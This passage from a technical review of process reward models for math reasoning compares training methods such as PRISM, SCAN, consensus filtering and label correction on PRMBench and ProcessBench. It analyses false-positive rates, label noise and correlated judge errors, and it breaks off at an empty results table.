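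That objective is sensible for choosing between steps, but it does not directly target the FPR. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier with these scores ranks the pair correctly but still accepts the wrong step.

The pairs come from PRM800K, where annotators sometimes labelled several alternatives for the same step. This gave about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raise the total to roughly 220,000 with "temporal lookahead", which treats a later step from the same solution as a wrong continuation of an earlier point.

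The curriculum then sorts the pairs into bins by the gap between the two scores. Training starts with pairs whose gap is above 0.5 and moves on to smaller gaps, down to 0.1. The curriculum leaves out pairs in which the wrong step scores higher, because Agrawal and colleagues consider them too difficult to learn from reliably. The bins contain about 12,000 pairs without lookahead and 132,000 with it.

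Leaving out the misranked pairs is the opposite of focal loss, which would give them the most weight. It protects the classifier from some mistaken labels, since a pair with swapped labels will often look misranked. But it also removes the wrong steps that the classifier overrates most, which should be the most important ones to correct when reducing false positives.

The starting point was the released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the test was PRMBench.

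| Training | Pairs | FPR | FNR | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released classifier | – | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss | 12,000 | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss and curriculum | 12,000 | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Cross-entropy with lookahead pairs | 132,000 | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Full method (PRISM) | 132,000 | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The full method cuts the FPR by 22 points, but the table does not show which part is responsible. The last row differs from the second by adding lookahead, the curriculum and eleven times as many pairs. The curriculum alone accounts for only half a point with 12,000 pairs, but it could matter more with the larger set. A run with the pairwise loss on all 132,000 pairs and no curriculum would help separate these effects.

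Agrawal and colleagues compared the losses more fairly by fine-tuning the classifier with each one on identical steps. The FPR fell to 67.3% with cross-entropy and to 61.8% with the pairwise loss. PRMBench has about 13,100 wrong steps, so the 5.5-point gap is much larger than the test's sampling error, though it could still vary between training runs.

The cross-entropy runs used balanced data, since every pair contains one correct step and one wrong one, yet the FPR fell by only about two points. By comparison, balancing the classes in the earlier example with 850 correct and 150 wrong steps lowered the FPR from 69% to 24%.

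The researchers fine-tuned a finished classifier instead of training one from scratch, so the result does not show that imbalance is harmless. More than half of the 132,000 pairs also had a score gap above 0.5, which means the correct step scored above 0.5 and the wrong one below it. The classifier already classified both steps in these pairs correctly, so there was little error left for cross-entropy to reduce. Still, the result does not support the idea that balanced data alone will fix a released classifier.

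### Whether a different threshold would do as well

PRISM lowers the FPR but triples the FNR. A stricter threshold would also trade one for the other, without any training. If the classifier's evidence follows the normal distributions assumed earlier, the published rates are enough to estimate how much of this change a new threshold could produce.

If a developer raised the released classifier's threshold until it rejected 12.7% of correct steps, as PRISM does, its FPR would fall to 47–49%, compared with 47.1% for PRISM. The range reflects a small inconsistency in the paper, which reports an FNR of 4.3% for the released classifier but an accuracy on correct steps that implies 4.6%. The PRMScore would rise to 67–68, so most or all of PRISM's gain on that score could also come from the threshold.

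The stages of the curriculum follow the same pattern. In a second PRISM run with different bins, the FPR fell from 65.6% after the first stage to 49.0% after the fourth, while the FNR rose from 5.4% to 11.0%. Under the same assumption, changing the threshold after the first stage would have given an FPR of about 51% at the same 11.0% FNR. When Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to ReasonEval-7B, the final FPR was 61.7% and the FNR was 13.6%. Changing the threshold on the original ReasonEval-7B would have given a slightly better FPR of about 58% at that FNR.

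These estimates depend on an assumption about the scores. Agrawal and colleagues plotted the FPR against the FNR across a range of thresholds, which is more direct evidence and should count for more than a calculation from a single pair of rates. They report that PRISM has a better trade-off than the released classifier, but they do not say how large the advantage is. The estimates suggest that it is small near the rates they report.

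ProcessBench provides another check. Each cell below gives the accuracy on flawed solutions and then on flawless ones.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released classifier | 71.0% / 96.4% | 67.0% / 91.1% | 54.6% / 85.5% | 54.8% / 83.4% |
| PRISM, third stage | 73.4% / 93.8% | 72.6% / 82.0% | 58.5% / 72.6% | 57.8% / 72.6% |

PRISM finds more errors on all four problem sets, but it also accepts fewer error-free solutions, and on the two olympiad-level sets the loss is much larger than the gain. A stricter threshold would produce much the same pattern. The average F1 falls from about 73 to about 72. On ProcessBench, only the first stage raises the average F1, by less than 0.2 points, despite the improvement on both benchmarks claimed in the abstract.

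The theoretical argument for PRISM also fits the results poorly. Agrawal and colleagues prove that pairwise training lowers the FPR at any given FNR, assuming that it raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of wrong steps by equal amounts. Under that assumption, the FNR at a fixed threshold would fall, but it rose from 4.3% to 12.7%, so the scores of many correct steps must have fallen too.

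One possible reason is that scores near 1 have little room to rise. Suppose a correct step scores 0.95 and a wrong one 0.80. The pairwise loss treats the two scores symmetrically, but a score responds less to a change in its logit as it approaches 1. The loss therefore pushes the wrong step's logit down more than three times as hard as it pushes the correct step's logit up. Over many pairs, this would lower the scores of plausible steps in general, including correct ones.

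### Correct steps that come too early

Temporal lookahead counts a step from later in a correct solution as wrong when it appears too early. In a correct solution to the coat problem, the writer finds the discount of 20 euros, the reduced price of 60 euros, the tax of 6 euros and the total of 66 euros. Lookahead can place the true statement "the total is 60 + 6 = 66 euros" directly after the first step and use it as a negative example. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that such a step may be correct on its own, but they count it as wrong because it skips the work that should come before it.

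This definition is reasonable when a classifier guides a model step by step, because jumping to the answer hides the reasoning. However, it may also teach the classifier to reject a competent solver's work for skipping an obvious line. These negatives also do not add examples of false statements, which the training data lacks.

PRISM's largest gains on PRMBench are in categories that concern how a solution is organised, rather than whether its statements are true. Its score rises from 55.0 to 66.0 for circular reasoning, from 57.7 to 62.4 for missing prerequisites, and from 49.1 to 53.5 for redundancy. It rises only from 71.7 to 73.8 for statements that contradict established facts, and barely changes for inconsistency between steps, from 67.4 to 67.5.

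Lookahead does not explain all of PRISM's improvement, since the version trained on 12,000 pairs without it already scores 63.2 on circular reasoning and 61.9 on missing prerequisites. The original pairs draw on PRM800K's neutral labels as well as its positive and negative ones, which could explain these scores if some of the negatives are steps that are true but add nothing. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a definition of a wrong step that is closer to PRMBench's.

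### Balance built into a reward

Reinforcement learning allows a different approach, balancing the reward within each solution. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a model that checks mathematical proofs. The model writes out its reasoning and then labels each step in text, so it is not a step classifier. The training labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and every step from the first error onwards counts as wrong.

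For a proof that contains an error, let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts and $R_i$ the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The step reward is their product,

$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i.$$

The step reward is the accuracy on correct steps multiplied by the accuracy on wrong steps. It makes up 70% of the total reward, and the remaining 30% depends on the verdict on the whole proof. If nine steps are correct and only the last is wrong, accepting every step gives a step accuracy of 90% but a step reward of 0. Rejecting every step also gives 0. Missing the one wrong step loses the whole step reward, while one false alarm loses a ninth of it, so the reward works like a class weight that adjusts to each proof.

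The two shares in the product are one minus the FNR and one minus the FPR for that proof. A verifier therefore can't offset a high FPR with accuracy on the more numerous correct steps. In a flawless proof, rejecting a single correct step loses the whole step reward, which discourages the verifier from rejecting too much. But if a proof's first step is wrong, all its steps count as wrong, and rejecting everything earns the full reward.

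Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train two 4B verifiers with this reward, one on their own proofs and the other on PRM800K, so their main experiment does not measure what the reward contributes. The first verifier labels every step correctly in 74.7% of the proofs in their own benchmark, compared with 60.3% for the second. On ProcessBench, the first has an F1 score of 74.9 and the second 83.0, while the untrained model scores 74.3. A verifier trained on PRM800K can therefore do well on ProcessBench despite that dataset's imbalanced labels, though the verifier's written reasoning may matter as much as the reward.

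Like any method that gives more weight to the rarer class, the product is also sensitive to correct steps mislabelled as wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check steps at which proofs first failed, 30 from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error. It judged 13 of the 30 sound in each class. The researchers attribute most of these to correct steps whose formal version failed in Lean for technical reasons. If such a step is the only one labelled wrong in a proof, a verifier that correctly accepts it gets a step reward of 0.

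## Training experiments that compare label sources and keep only agreed labels

Comparing released classifiers does not isolate the effect of their labels, because the classifiers differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They labelled 860,000 solutions from Qwen2-Math-Instruct models twice, once by Monte Carlo sampling and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and trained the same 7B base model on each set of labels. They also trained it on two public datasets, Math-Shepherd, which has Monte Carlo labels, and PRM800K, which has human labels.

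Each cell below gives the accuracy on flawed ProcessBench solutions, then on flawless ones.

| Labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 | 46.5 |
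| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |

The classifier trained on judge labels accepts nearly everything. On OlympiadBench, it passes 97.1% of flawless solutions but locates only 24.7% of the errors. The classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions locates half as many errors and rejects more than half of the flawless solutions.

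We can roughly convert these results to per-step rates if we assume that an Omni-MATH solution has eight steps, the first error typically occurs at step 4, and mistakes are independent across steps.

| Labels | Wrong steps accepted (FPR) | Correct steps rejected (FNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 860,000 | 85% | 7% |
| Judge, 860,000 | 77% | 0.6% |
| Human, 264,000 | 69% | 2% |

The classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels therefore accepts most wrong steps, even though it rejects nearly half of the flawless solutions. It is worse than the judge-trained classifier at both rejecting wrong steps and accepting flawless solutions, so a different threshold cannot explain the gap.

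Differences in threshold could explain much of the gap between the classifiers trained on judge and human labels. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier, a threshold strict enough to match the human-trained classifier's FNR would lower the judge-trained classifier's FPR to about 63%. Matching that FNR would raise the Monte Carlo-trained classifier's FPR to about 95%. On these assumptions, judge labels mostly misplace the threshold, while Monte Carlo labels also make the classifier worse at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

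The Monte Carlo classifier has the best F1 of the four (74.0) on the easy GSM8K problems. It passes far fewer flawless solutions on the harder sets, while the judge-trained classifier passes at least 94% on every set. A classifier that had learned to predict the completer's success would show this pattern, because it would give low scores to correct steps in problems the completer rarely solves. But the Math-Shepherd classifier, also trained on Monte Carlo labels, passes at least 93% of flawless solutions on every set. Whether Monte Carlo labels make a classifier reject correct steps must therefore depend on the problems, the solutions and the completer.

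The human labels did best despite having the fewest samples, and they generalised to olympiad problems even though PRM800K covers only MATH. The comparison with human labels is less controlled, because PRM800K contains different solutions, written by different models. Its definition of a wrong step is also closer to the one in ProcessBench, where human experts marked the errors. The ten-point lead over judge labels may therefore overstate how much more accurate the human labels are.

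More Monte Carlo data did not close the gap. In an earlier trial, Zhang and colleagues used at least three million solutions, six to eight for each of about 500,000 problems, and the average F1 was 40.2. They conclude that Monte Carlo labelling improves with scale, because 860,000 samples gave a better result than Math-Shepherd's 440,000. However, those two datasets also differ in their solutions and completers, and the trial with three million solutions brought almost no further gain.

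The ranking reverses when the classifiers select answers by Best-of-8, where the Monte Carlo classifier does best and the human-trained one second worst.

### How consensus filtering works

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic label sources, Monte Carlo sampling and the judge. With Monte Carlo sampling, the first error is the first step with a hard label of 0. They gave the judge the problem and the solution, but not the known answer, and told it to analyse each paragraph in turn, recalculate where useful, and stop at the first mistake. Consensus filtering keeps a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step or neither finds an error.

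Four invented cases illustrate the rule. Two of them use the coat solution, in which step 3 calculates the tax from the old price.

| Solution | First error, Monte Carlo | First error, judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat; one continuation from step 3 still reaches 66 | Step 4 | Step 3 | Dropped |
| Coat; no continuation from step 3 reaches 66 | Step 3 | Step 3 | Kept, with labels 1, 1, 0 |
| A flawless olympiad solution; the completer always fails after step 2 | Step 2 | None | Dropped |
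| A right answer that rests on an unproved claim in step 4 | None | None | Kept, with every label 1 |

The filter removes the coat solution when Monte Carlo sampling places the error one step too late, and it also removes the olympiad solution that has an underestimated label. It keeps the unproved claim as a correct step because the completer can build on the claim and the judge does not mark it as an error.

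About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. The classifier trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge labels.

Zhang and colleagues present this as a gain in data efficiency. The filter reduces the data used in training, but the developer still has to generate eight continuations per step and have a judge evaluate every solution, including the 60% that the filter discards. The experiment also lacks a control that trains on a random 40% of the judge labels. Li and colleagues found that a random quarter of their Monte Carlo data did nearly as well as all of it, so a random subset might have matched the full set here too. The improvement over Monte Carlo labels is harder to dismiss, but it could come largely from the judge rather than the filter.

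### Hard labels, soft labels and the threshold

In a second run, Zhang and colleagues started with 3 million solutions, of which 1.5 million passed the filter. They used both sets to compare hard labels with soft labels.

Before filtering, the choice between hard and soft labels made little difference, and both gave an average F1 of 40.2 in the earlier trial. After filtering, hard labels did substantially better on both ProcessBench and Best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction the classifier has to learn. Soft labels estimated from eight continuations are also imprecise, with a standard error of 18 percentage points if the true success rate is 50%.

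Another possible reason is that, with soft labels, the judge affects which solutions are kept but not how their steps are labeled. Suppose one of eight continuations from a step succeeds and the judge finds no fault with the step. After filtering, the step's hard label is 1, which matches the judge's verdict, but its soft label is still 0.125, so the classifier learns to give a low score to a step that both sources accepted. The classifiers also differed in their loss, which was cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft labels.

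Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of a step's eight continuations should succeed before the step counts as correct. Using the unfiltered 3 million solutions, they raised the threshold on the success rate from 1/8 to 7/8 in increments of 1/8. Performance fell on both tests as the threshold rose. The most lenient rule, which labels a step as wrong only if all eight continuations fail, performed best.

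A likely reason for this result is that a stricter rule produces more underestimated labels, although it produces fewer overestimated ones. The unfiltered hard-label classifier already rejected a step in 72% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions, so more underestimated labels would probably have made it worse. A stricter rule also shortens the training solutions, because Zhang and colleagues discard every step after the first negative label.

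The best threshold may differ for filtered data or another completer. A stricter rule might suit a completer that recovers from most mistakes.

### What has passed the released classifier

Zhang and colleagues built their released classifiers the same way, with hard labels and consensus filtering. The 7B model reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 73.5 in early 2025, and the 72B model reached 78.3.

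The filter alone cannot easily explain the released model's score of 73.5. On the 860,000 solutions, filtering gave a score close to the 46.5 from judge labels. The released model was trained on about four times as many filtered solutions, some of them from the newer Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models. More data had brought almost no gain without the filter, so the filter and the additional data may have worked together. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained on judge labels for the full 3 million solutions, which would show how much requiring agreement with Monte Carlo labels added.

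Several models have since passed 73.5, but they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3 for both GenPRM-7B and its own 4B model, and 75.8 for its 14B model. The GPRM models also read the steps after the one they are checking, which a step classifier does not. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' 4B verifier, trained on PRM800K, reached 83.0.

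*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) still lists the two Qwen classifiers at 73.5 and 78.3, so the larger one remains ahead of GPRM's 14B model. All of them score below o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model that reached 87.9 as a judge.

The averages don't show which kinds of mistakes each model makes. On OlympiadBench, GPRM's 14B model finds more of the errors than Qwen's 7B classifier (70.8% versus 55.7%) but passes fewer of the flawless solutions (77.4% versus 85.5%). On GSM8K, Qwen's classifier is better on both measures. Small differences between papers also need caution, because GenPRM-7B has a PRMScore of 67.4 in the GPRM comparison, whereas Agrawal and colleagues measured 50.5.

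### Whether the filter mainly copies the judge

A 72B model helped choose the training data for a 7B classifier, so the classifier's accuracy may come from the larger model's knowledge. Ding and colleagues take this view, listing the released 7B model as trained with Monte Carlo labels and knowledge distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). Comparing this classifier with one trained only on Monte Carlo labels therefore also compares using a 72B judge with not using one.

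Copying the judge cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier has a higher average F1 on ProcessBench (73.5) than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that helped to train it (61.2). The classifier trained only on the judge's labels scored 46.5, lower than the judge itself.

Monte Carlo sampling could catch errors the judge misses, because it uses the known answers, which the judge does not see. If the judge overlooks an arithmetic slip that leads every continuation to a wrong answer, the two sources disagree and the filter drops the solution. But the released model's advantage could also come from its specialised base model or from having many more solutions. The missing experiment with judge labels on all 3 million solutions would also help separate these explanations.

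Ding and colleagues' best classifier, trained without a judge on 197,000 Monte Carlo samples, matches the released model's 70.1% on Best-of-8. However, this test barely separates the models, as the classifier trained on Math-Shepherd labels scores 68.3%.

### What the filter discards

Completers fail more often on hard problems, and judges miss more errors there. The two sources should therefore disagree more often about solutions to hard problems, and the filter should remove more of those solutions. If the sources agreed on 70% of solutions to easy problems and 20% of solutions to hard ones, easy problems would account for 78% of an evenly split dataset after filtering.

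Filtering does not seem to have hurt the released 7B classifier much on hard problems. Its F1 lead over the classifier trained on human labels is 14 points on GSM8K, and it is larger on two harder benchmarks, at 17 points on OlympiadBench and 22 on Omni-MATH. The classifier might have done even better with more hard solutions in its training data.

The filter can also make the class imbalance worse. Suppose the 850 correct and 150 wrong steps from the earlier example have Monte Carlo labels that are mistaken for 5% of the correct steps and 57% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the judge flags 1% of correct steps and misses half of the wrong ones, roughly in line with its ProcessBench results, and that its mistakes are independent of the completer's. For simplicity, the filter works on single steps.

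| | Monte Carlo labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps labelled "correct" | 807.5 | 799.4 |
| Wrong steps labelled "correct" | 85.5 | 42.8 |
| Correct steps labelled "wrong" | 42.5 | 0.4 |
| Wrong steps labelled "wrong" | 64.5 | 32.3 |
| "Correct" labels for each "wrong" one | 8.3 | 25.8 |

The filter removes nearly all the underestimated labels, which raises the reliability of "wrong" labels from 60% to 99%. But it triples the class imbalance, and 57% of the remaining wrong steps are still labelled "correct", the same share as before.

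That share depends on what fraction of wrong steps the judge misses. If it missed only 34%, the lower limit estimated earlier for GSM8K, the share would fall to 41%. If it missed 54%, the lower limit for Omni-MATH, the share would rise to 61%. When a judge misses more than half of the wrong steps, keeping only the labels it agrees with is more likely to keep a "correct" label on a wrong step than a "wrong" label.

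The released classifier did better than this example suggests. Its FPR on Omni-MATH, calculated as before, is about 41%, compared with 82% for the unfiltered hard-label classifier. The completer and the judge probably missed fewer errors in the training data than the example assumes, perhaps because the problems were easier.

The actual filter drops whole solutions, so its effect on the balance could be smaller or larger. Zhang and colleagues do not report the ratio of correct to wrong steps before and after filtering, but a developer can easily measure it. Filtering also makes the "wrong" labels cleaner, so giving them more weight should be safer.

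### Errors that two sources share

The calculation above assumes that the two sources make independent mistakes. If they tend to miss the same errors, agreement between them is weaker evidence.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this dependence for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Their main bank had ten judges, made up of five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would give equally precise information is about

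$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Ten judges were therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones by this measure.

Suppose two sources each mislabel 20% of wrong steps, and a filter keeps only the steps on which they agree. If their mistakes are independent, about 6% of the wrong steps it keeps are mislabeled. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.21, the figure is 10%. At 0.56, it is 15%, so the filter removes much less of the noise.

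Hossain and colleagues found the higher correlation, 0.56, among three frontier models from different companies. These judges were right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different companies' models helped little, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Pairing a frontier model with an open-weight model gave a correlation of only 0.07. Mixing strong and weak judges may therefore give more independent evidence than mixing judges from different companies, although the weak ones make more mistakes.

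It is unclear how far these figures apply to consensus filtering. Hossain and colleagues studied preferences between answers, where each judge sees the same two texts. Monte Carlo labelling works very differently from a judge that reads a step and looks for faults, so their errors could have a correlation below 0.21.

It could also be higher for certain errors, such as true but unproved claims, which both sources easily miss. In Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, the solutions, continuations and verdicts all came from Qwen models, which may share blind spots. But Hossain and colleagues found no consistent effect of model family. On one dataset, judges from the same family had more correlated errors than judges from different families, but on another their errors were less correlated.

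Discounting the votes of judges with correlated errors does not reliably solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues tried two filters designed to do this. One improved the selected data when they deliberately gave a subgroup of judges shared errors, but neither beat plain majority voting on eight natural factuality datasets. They recommend checking the voting rule on about 100 trusted examples. The developer of a step classifier could measure shared errors directly by having people label a sample of the solutions that pass the filter.

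Some evidence suggests that agreement between different models is useful even though they share some errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes training a problem-solving model on its own solutions, filtered by their answers. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose 4.5 points when the filter kept only solutions whose answers matched a consensus of other models. It rose 1.5 points when the answers had to match the model's own most common answer, and 5.5 points when they had to match the known answers.

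The researchers attribute the difference to mistakes that a model repeats but other models do not share. Each result comes from one training run, and accuracy fell slightly on two other benchmarks. The experiment filtered final answers, and models can agree on those more reliably than on where an error occurs.

### Sorting steps by two kinds of agreement

Consensus filtering discards a solution whenever the labellers disagree about any part of it. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) try to keep some of the doubtful steps by looking at how the labellers judged similar steps.

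The questions are about biology, and a typical one asks whether switching off one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another. Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 solutions with more than 4.2 million steps. Qwen3-32B judged each step under three prompts that gave it different amounts of background information, and three smaller Qwen3 models supplied Monte Carlo labels. A step got a Monte Carlo label of correct if its success rate reached one half, a stricter rule than the one that worked best for Zhang and colleagues. The training label was the majority vote.

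The first kind of agreement is self-consensus, which is one minus the variance of a step's labels. With six labels, it is 1 if all agree, about 0.86 if one dissents and 0.75 if they split evenly. The second is neighbourhood consensus, the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. It measures whether the labellers agreed on each of those steps, not whether the steps received the same label. Two thresholds divide the steps into four patterns, P1 to P4.

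Chan and colleagues use the patterns for balanced sampling and for masking. Balanced sampling builds a smaller training set one solution at a time. At each turn, it finds the pattern whose share of the steps chosen so far is furthest below a quarter, and adds the solution with the highest concentration of that pattern. Masking sets the loss to zero on steps with certain patterns but keeps those steps in the text that the classifier reads, so they can still provide context for later steps.

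The main test is Best-of-8 on final answers, so it does not measure how many wrong steps the classifiers accept. The table gives F1 for a cell type that was absent from training.

| Pattern | Labellers agree on the step | Labellers agree on similar steps | F1, this pattern alone | F1, together with P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Yes | 63.4 | – |
| P2 | Yes | No | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| P3 | No | Yes | 57.5 | 64.7 |
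| P4 | No | No | 52.4 | 64.2 |

Training on all the labels gave 64.0. Training on P1 alone came close with about 62% of the labels, which suggests that the other 38% add little. But P1's lead over the other three patterns may partly reflect its larger size.

Chan and colleagues emphasise the result for P1 and P3 because it suggests that agreement on similar steps can make up for disagreement on the step itself. But this pair beat the others by only half a point, and adding P4, which should be the noisiest pattern, helped as much as adding P2. The sorting is better at identifying labels that are poor on their own than at showing which ones are worth adding to P1.

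Balanced sampling had mixed results. On the unseen cell type, training on a balanced subset of 100,000 solutions gave an F1 of about 64.5, slightly above the full set's 64.0. When a different model wrote the candidate solutions, the full set scored 73.7, while two versions of the subset, which used different measures of similarity between genes, scored 72.3 and 72.4.

The judge's size made almost no difference in these experiments. Labels from the 4B model gave an average F1 of 68.6 across the four cell types, and labels from the 32B model gave 68.5. Both classifiers were far better at choosing answers than the 32B judge, which scored 50.7. As with the Qwen classifier, the use of known answers in labelling may explain the gap. Here even the judge was given the right answer when it labelled the training steps. That may improve its labels, but it also gives them a source of error in common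 with the Monte Carlo labels, because both may favour a flawed step that leads to the right answer.

The patterns ranked differently on a separate task, which links genetic variants to diseases. With one of the two similarity measures, training on P4 alone gave 85.2% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for P1 alone, and training on both gave the best result. This contradicts Chan and colleagues' statement that P1 is the strongest single pattern across models and tasks. However, the test set has only about 146 questions, so the six-point gap is about nine answers.

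## Training experiments that correct or down-weight doubtful labels

Consensus filtering discards a solution when its labels look doubtful. A developer can instead keep the solution and change the doubtful labels, or give them less weight in training.

Published scores are a poor way to compare these methods. Classifiers built on Qwen's 7B mathematics models and trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels have average ProcessBench F1 scores of 28.9, 30.4 or 40.1, depending on the dataset. These differences are as large as many improvements researchers report, so the best evidence for a method is a comparison with a control that uses the same data and base model.

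### Adjusting labels for the completer's ability

Ding and colleagues used their audit of Monte Carlo noise to design a training method, also called SCAN. It works in four stages:

1. The completer answers each of 7,500 MATH training questions 64 or 128 times, which gives its self-confidence (its share of right answers) on that question.
2. On questions with high self-confidence, solutions with right answers enter the training set with every step labelled correct.
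3. For solutions with wrong answers to confident questions, the completer writes eight continuations from each step in turn, until it reaches a step from which all eight fail. That step is the predicted error and gets a label of 0.
4. The two steps before the predicted error get soft labels, and all earlier steps get a label of 1.

If $c_t$ is the share of continuations from step $t$ that succeed and $SC(q)$ is the self-confidence on the question, the soft label is

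$$\hat y_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC(q)},\,1\right).$$

If the completer solves a question 60% of the time from scratch, and 30% of its continuations from the step before the predicted error succeed, the new label is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The usual hard label would be 1 and the usual soft label 0.3. A success rate of 60% or more from that step gives a new label of 1, because the solution so far has not reduced the completer's chances.

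The division keeps correct steps from getting low labels merely because the question is hard for the completer. It does not identify wrong steps that the completer can recover from. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 60% of the time, that step also gets a label of 1.

The division also magnifies sampling error. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 30%, it raises the standard error from 0.16 to 0.27. With the training set fixed at 30,000 samples, Ding and colleagues got better classifiers when they estimated self-confidence from 128 attempts per question rather than 64.

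Skipping the continuations for solutions with right answers saves a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution would need 80. Ding and colleagues put the total computation at 6% of what ordinary Monte Carlo labelling requires. But any flawed step in these solutions enters the training data as correct, and they acknowledge that their method cannot detect such steps.

### What the SCAN controls show

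The abstract reports an increase in ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when prompted to act as a judge, without any classifier training, so the increase includes the benefit of training a classifier at all. The same model scores 28.9 after training on Math-Shepherd's uncorrected labels, although that dataset contains different solutions.

A closer control uses 100,000 samples with and without SCAN's noise reduction, both with extra supervision from QwQ-32B as a judge. With SCAN, F1 rises from 52.5 to 60.8 and Best-of-8 accuracy rises from 69.0% to 70.3%. The 8.3-point gain in F1 is the best available estimate of what SCAN contributes, but it reflects both the choice of questions and the change in labels.

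Ding and colleagues also add the parts one at a time. They report that the soft labels near the predicted error and the division by self-confidence both help, but they show the sizes of these effects only in a chart. Softening the labels of two steps worked better than softening none or all.

Using ProcessBench, they also estimated that SCAN reduced the noise ratio from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama 3.1 8B as the completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Part of this reduction probably comes from leaving out questions with low self-confidence, where underestimated labels are most common, rather than from correcting labels.

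The final SCAN classifier has an F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for the same base model trained on PRM800K's human labels. Its lead comes from the easier problems, as it is 12.7 points ahead on GSM8K but 4.8 points behind on OlympiadBench. On OlympiadBench it passes only 47.8% of flawless solutions, compared with 87.3% for the classifier trained on human labels. Under the earlier assumptions about Omni-MATH (eight steps, a first error at step 4 and independent mistakes), the SCAN classifier accepts about 52% of wrong steps and rejects 8% of correct ones.

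It also caught more calculation errors (15 of 20 sampled) than logical errors (9 of 20) or conceptual errors (10 of 20). The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense for Monte Carlo labels, because an arithmetic slip usually changes the answer, while an unjustified claim may not.

All these labels also depend on correct reference answers. Adding synthetic problems from the Numina-Math collection made the classifier worse, and Ding and colleagues suspect that many of those problems had wrong answers or no solution.

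### Discounting continuations that repair a step

Xie and colleagues try to prevent overestimated labels. They start with eight continuations from each of about a million steps in 128,000 solutions. A judge then reads each successful continuation. If the continuation succeeded by correcting an error in the step, it counts as a failure for that step.

In the coat solution, one of the eight continuations from step 3 reaches 66 euros by recalculating the tax. If the judge detects this repair, the number of successes falls from one to zero and the hard label changes from 1 to 0.

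The correction can change a label from "correct" to "wrong" but not the reverse, so a correct step from which every continuation failed stays mislabeled. It works best on steps that the completer rarely repairs, because a single undetected repair keeps the label at 1. If the judge detects each repair independently with 80% probability, it corrects the label 80% of the time when one continuation succeeds but only 41% of the time when four do.

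The method is closer to ordinary judging than its description suggests. Under the prompt, the judge decides whether the step "is actually correct", with the continuation as additional evidence. It could therefore reject a step for a mistake it detects in the step itself, even if the continuation never mentions that mistake.

Xie and colleagues compared the new labels with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. With a 7B judge, label F1 rose by 3.3 to 16.4 points across seven completers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the completer they used to build the training set, F1 rose from 0.671 to 0.729, but accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%.

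If F1 refers to wrong steps, which fits a method that only adds "wrong" labels, those four figures imply that the judge corrected the labels of about 7% of all steps and introduced errors in about 4%. The corrected data has fewer overestimated labels but more underestimated ones, and about 30% of its labels are still incorrect.

### Letting the classifier change its own training labels

Xie and colleagues then train a classifier on the corrected labels. If its score for a step differs from the current label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score. A step with a label of 1 and a score of 0.25 would get a new label of 0.25. They retrain on the revised labels and repeat this for three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

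The three classifiers below use the same solutions and base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each cell gives accuracy on flawed ProcessBench solutions, then on flawless ones.

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
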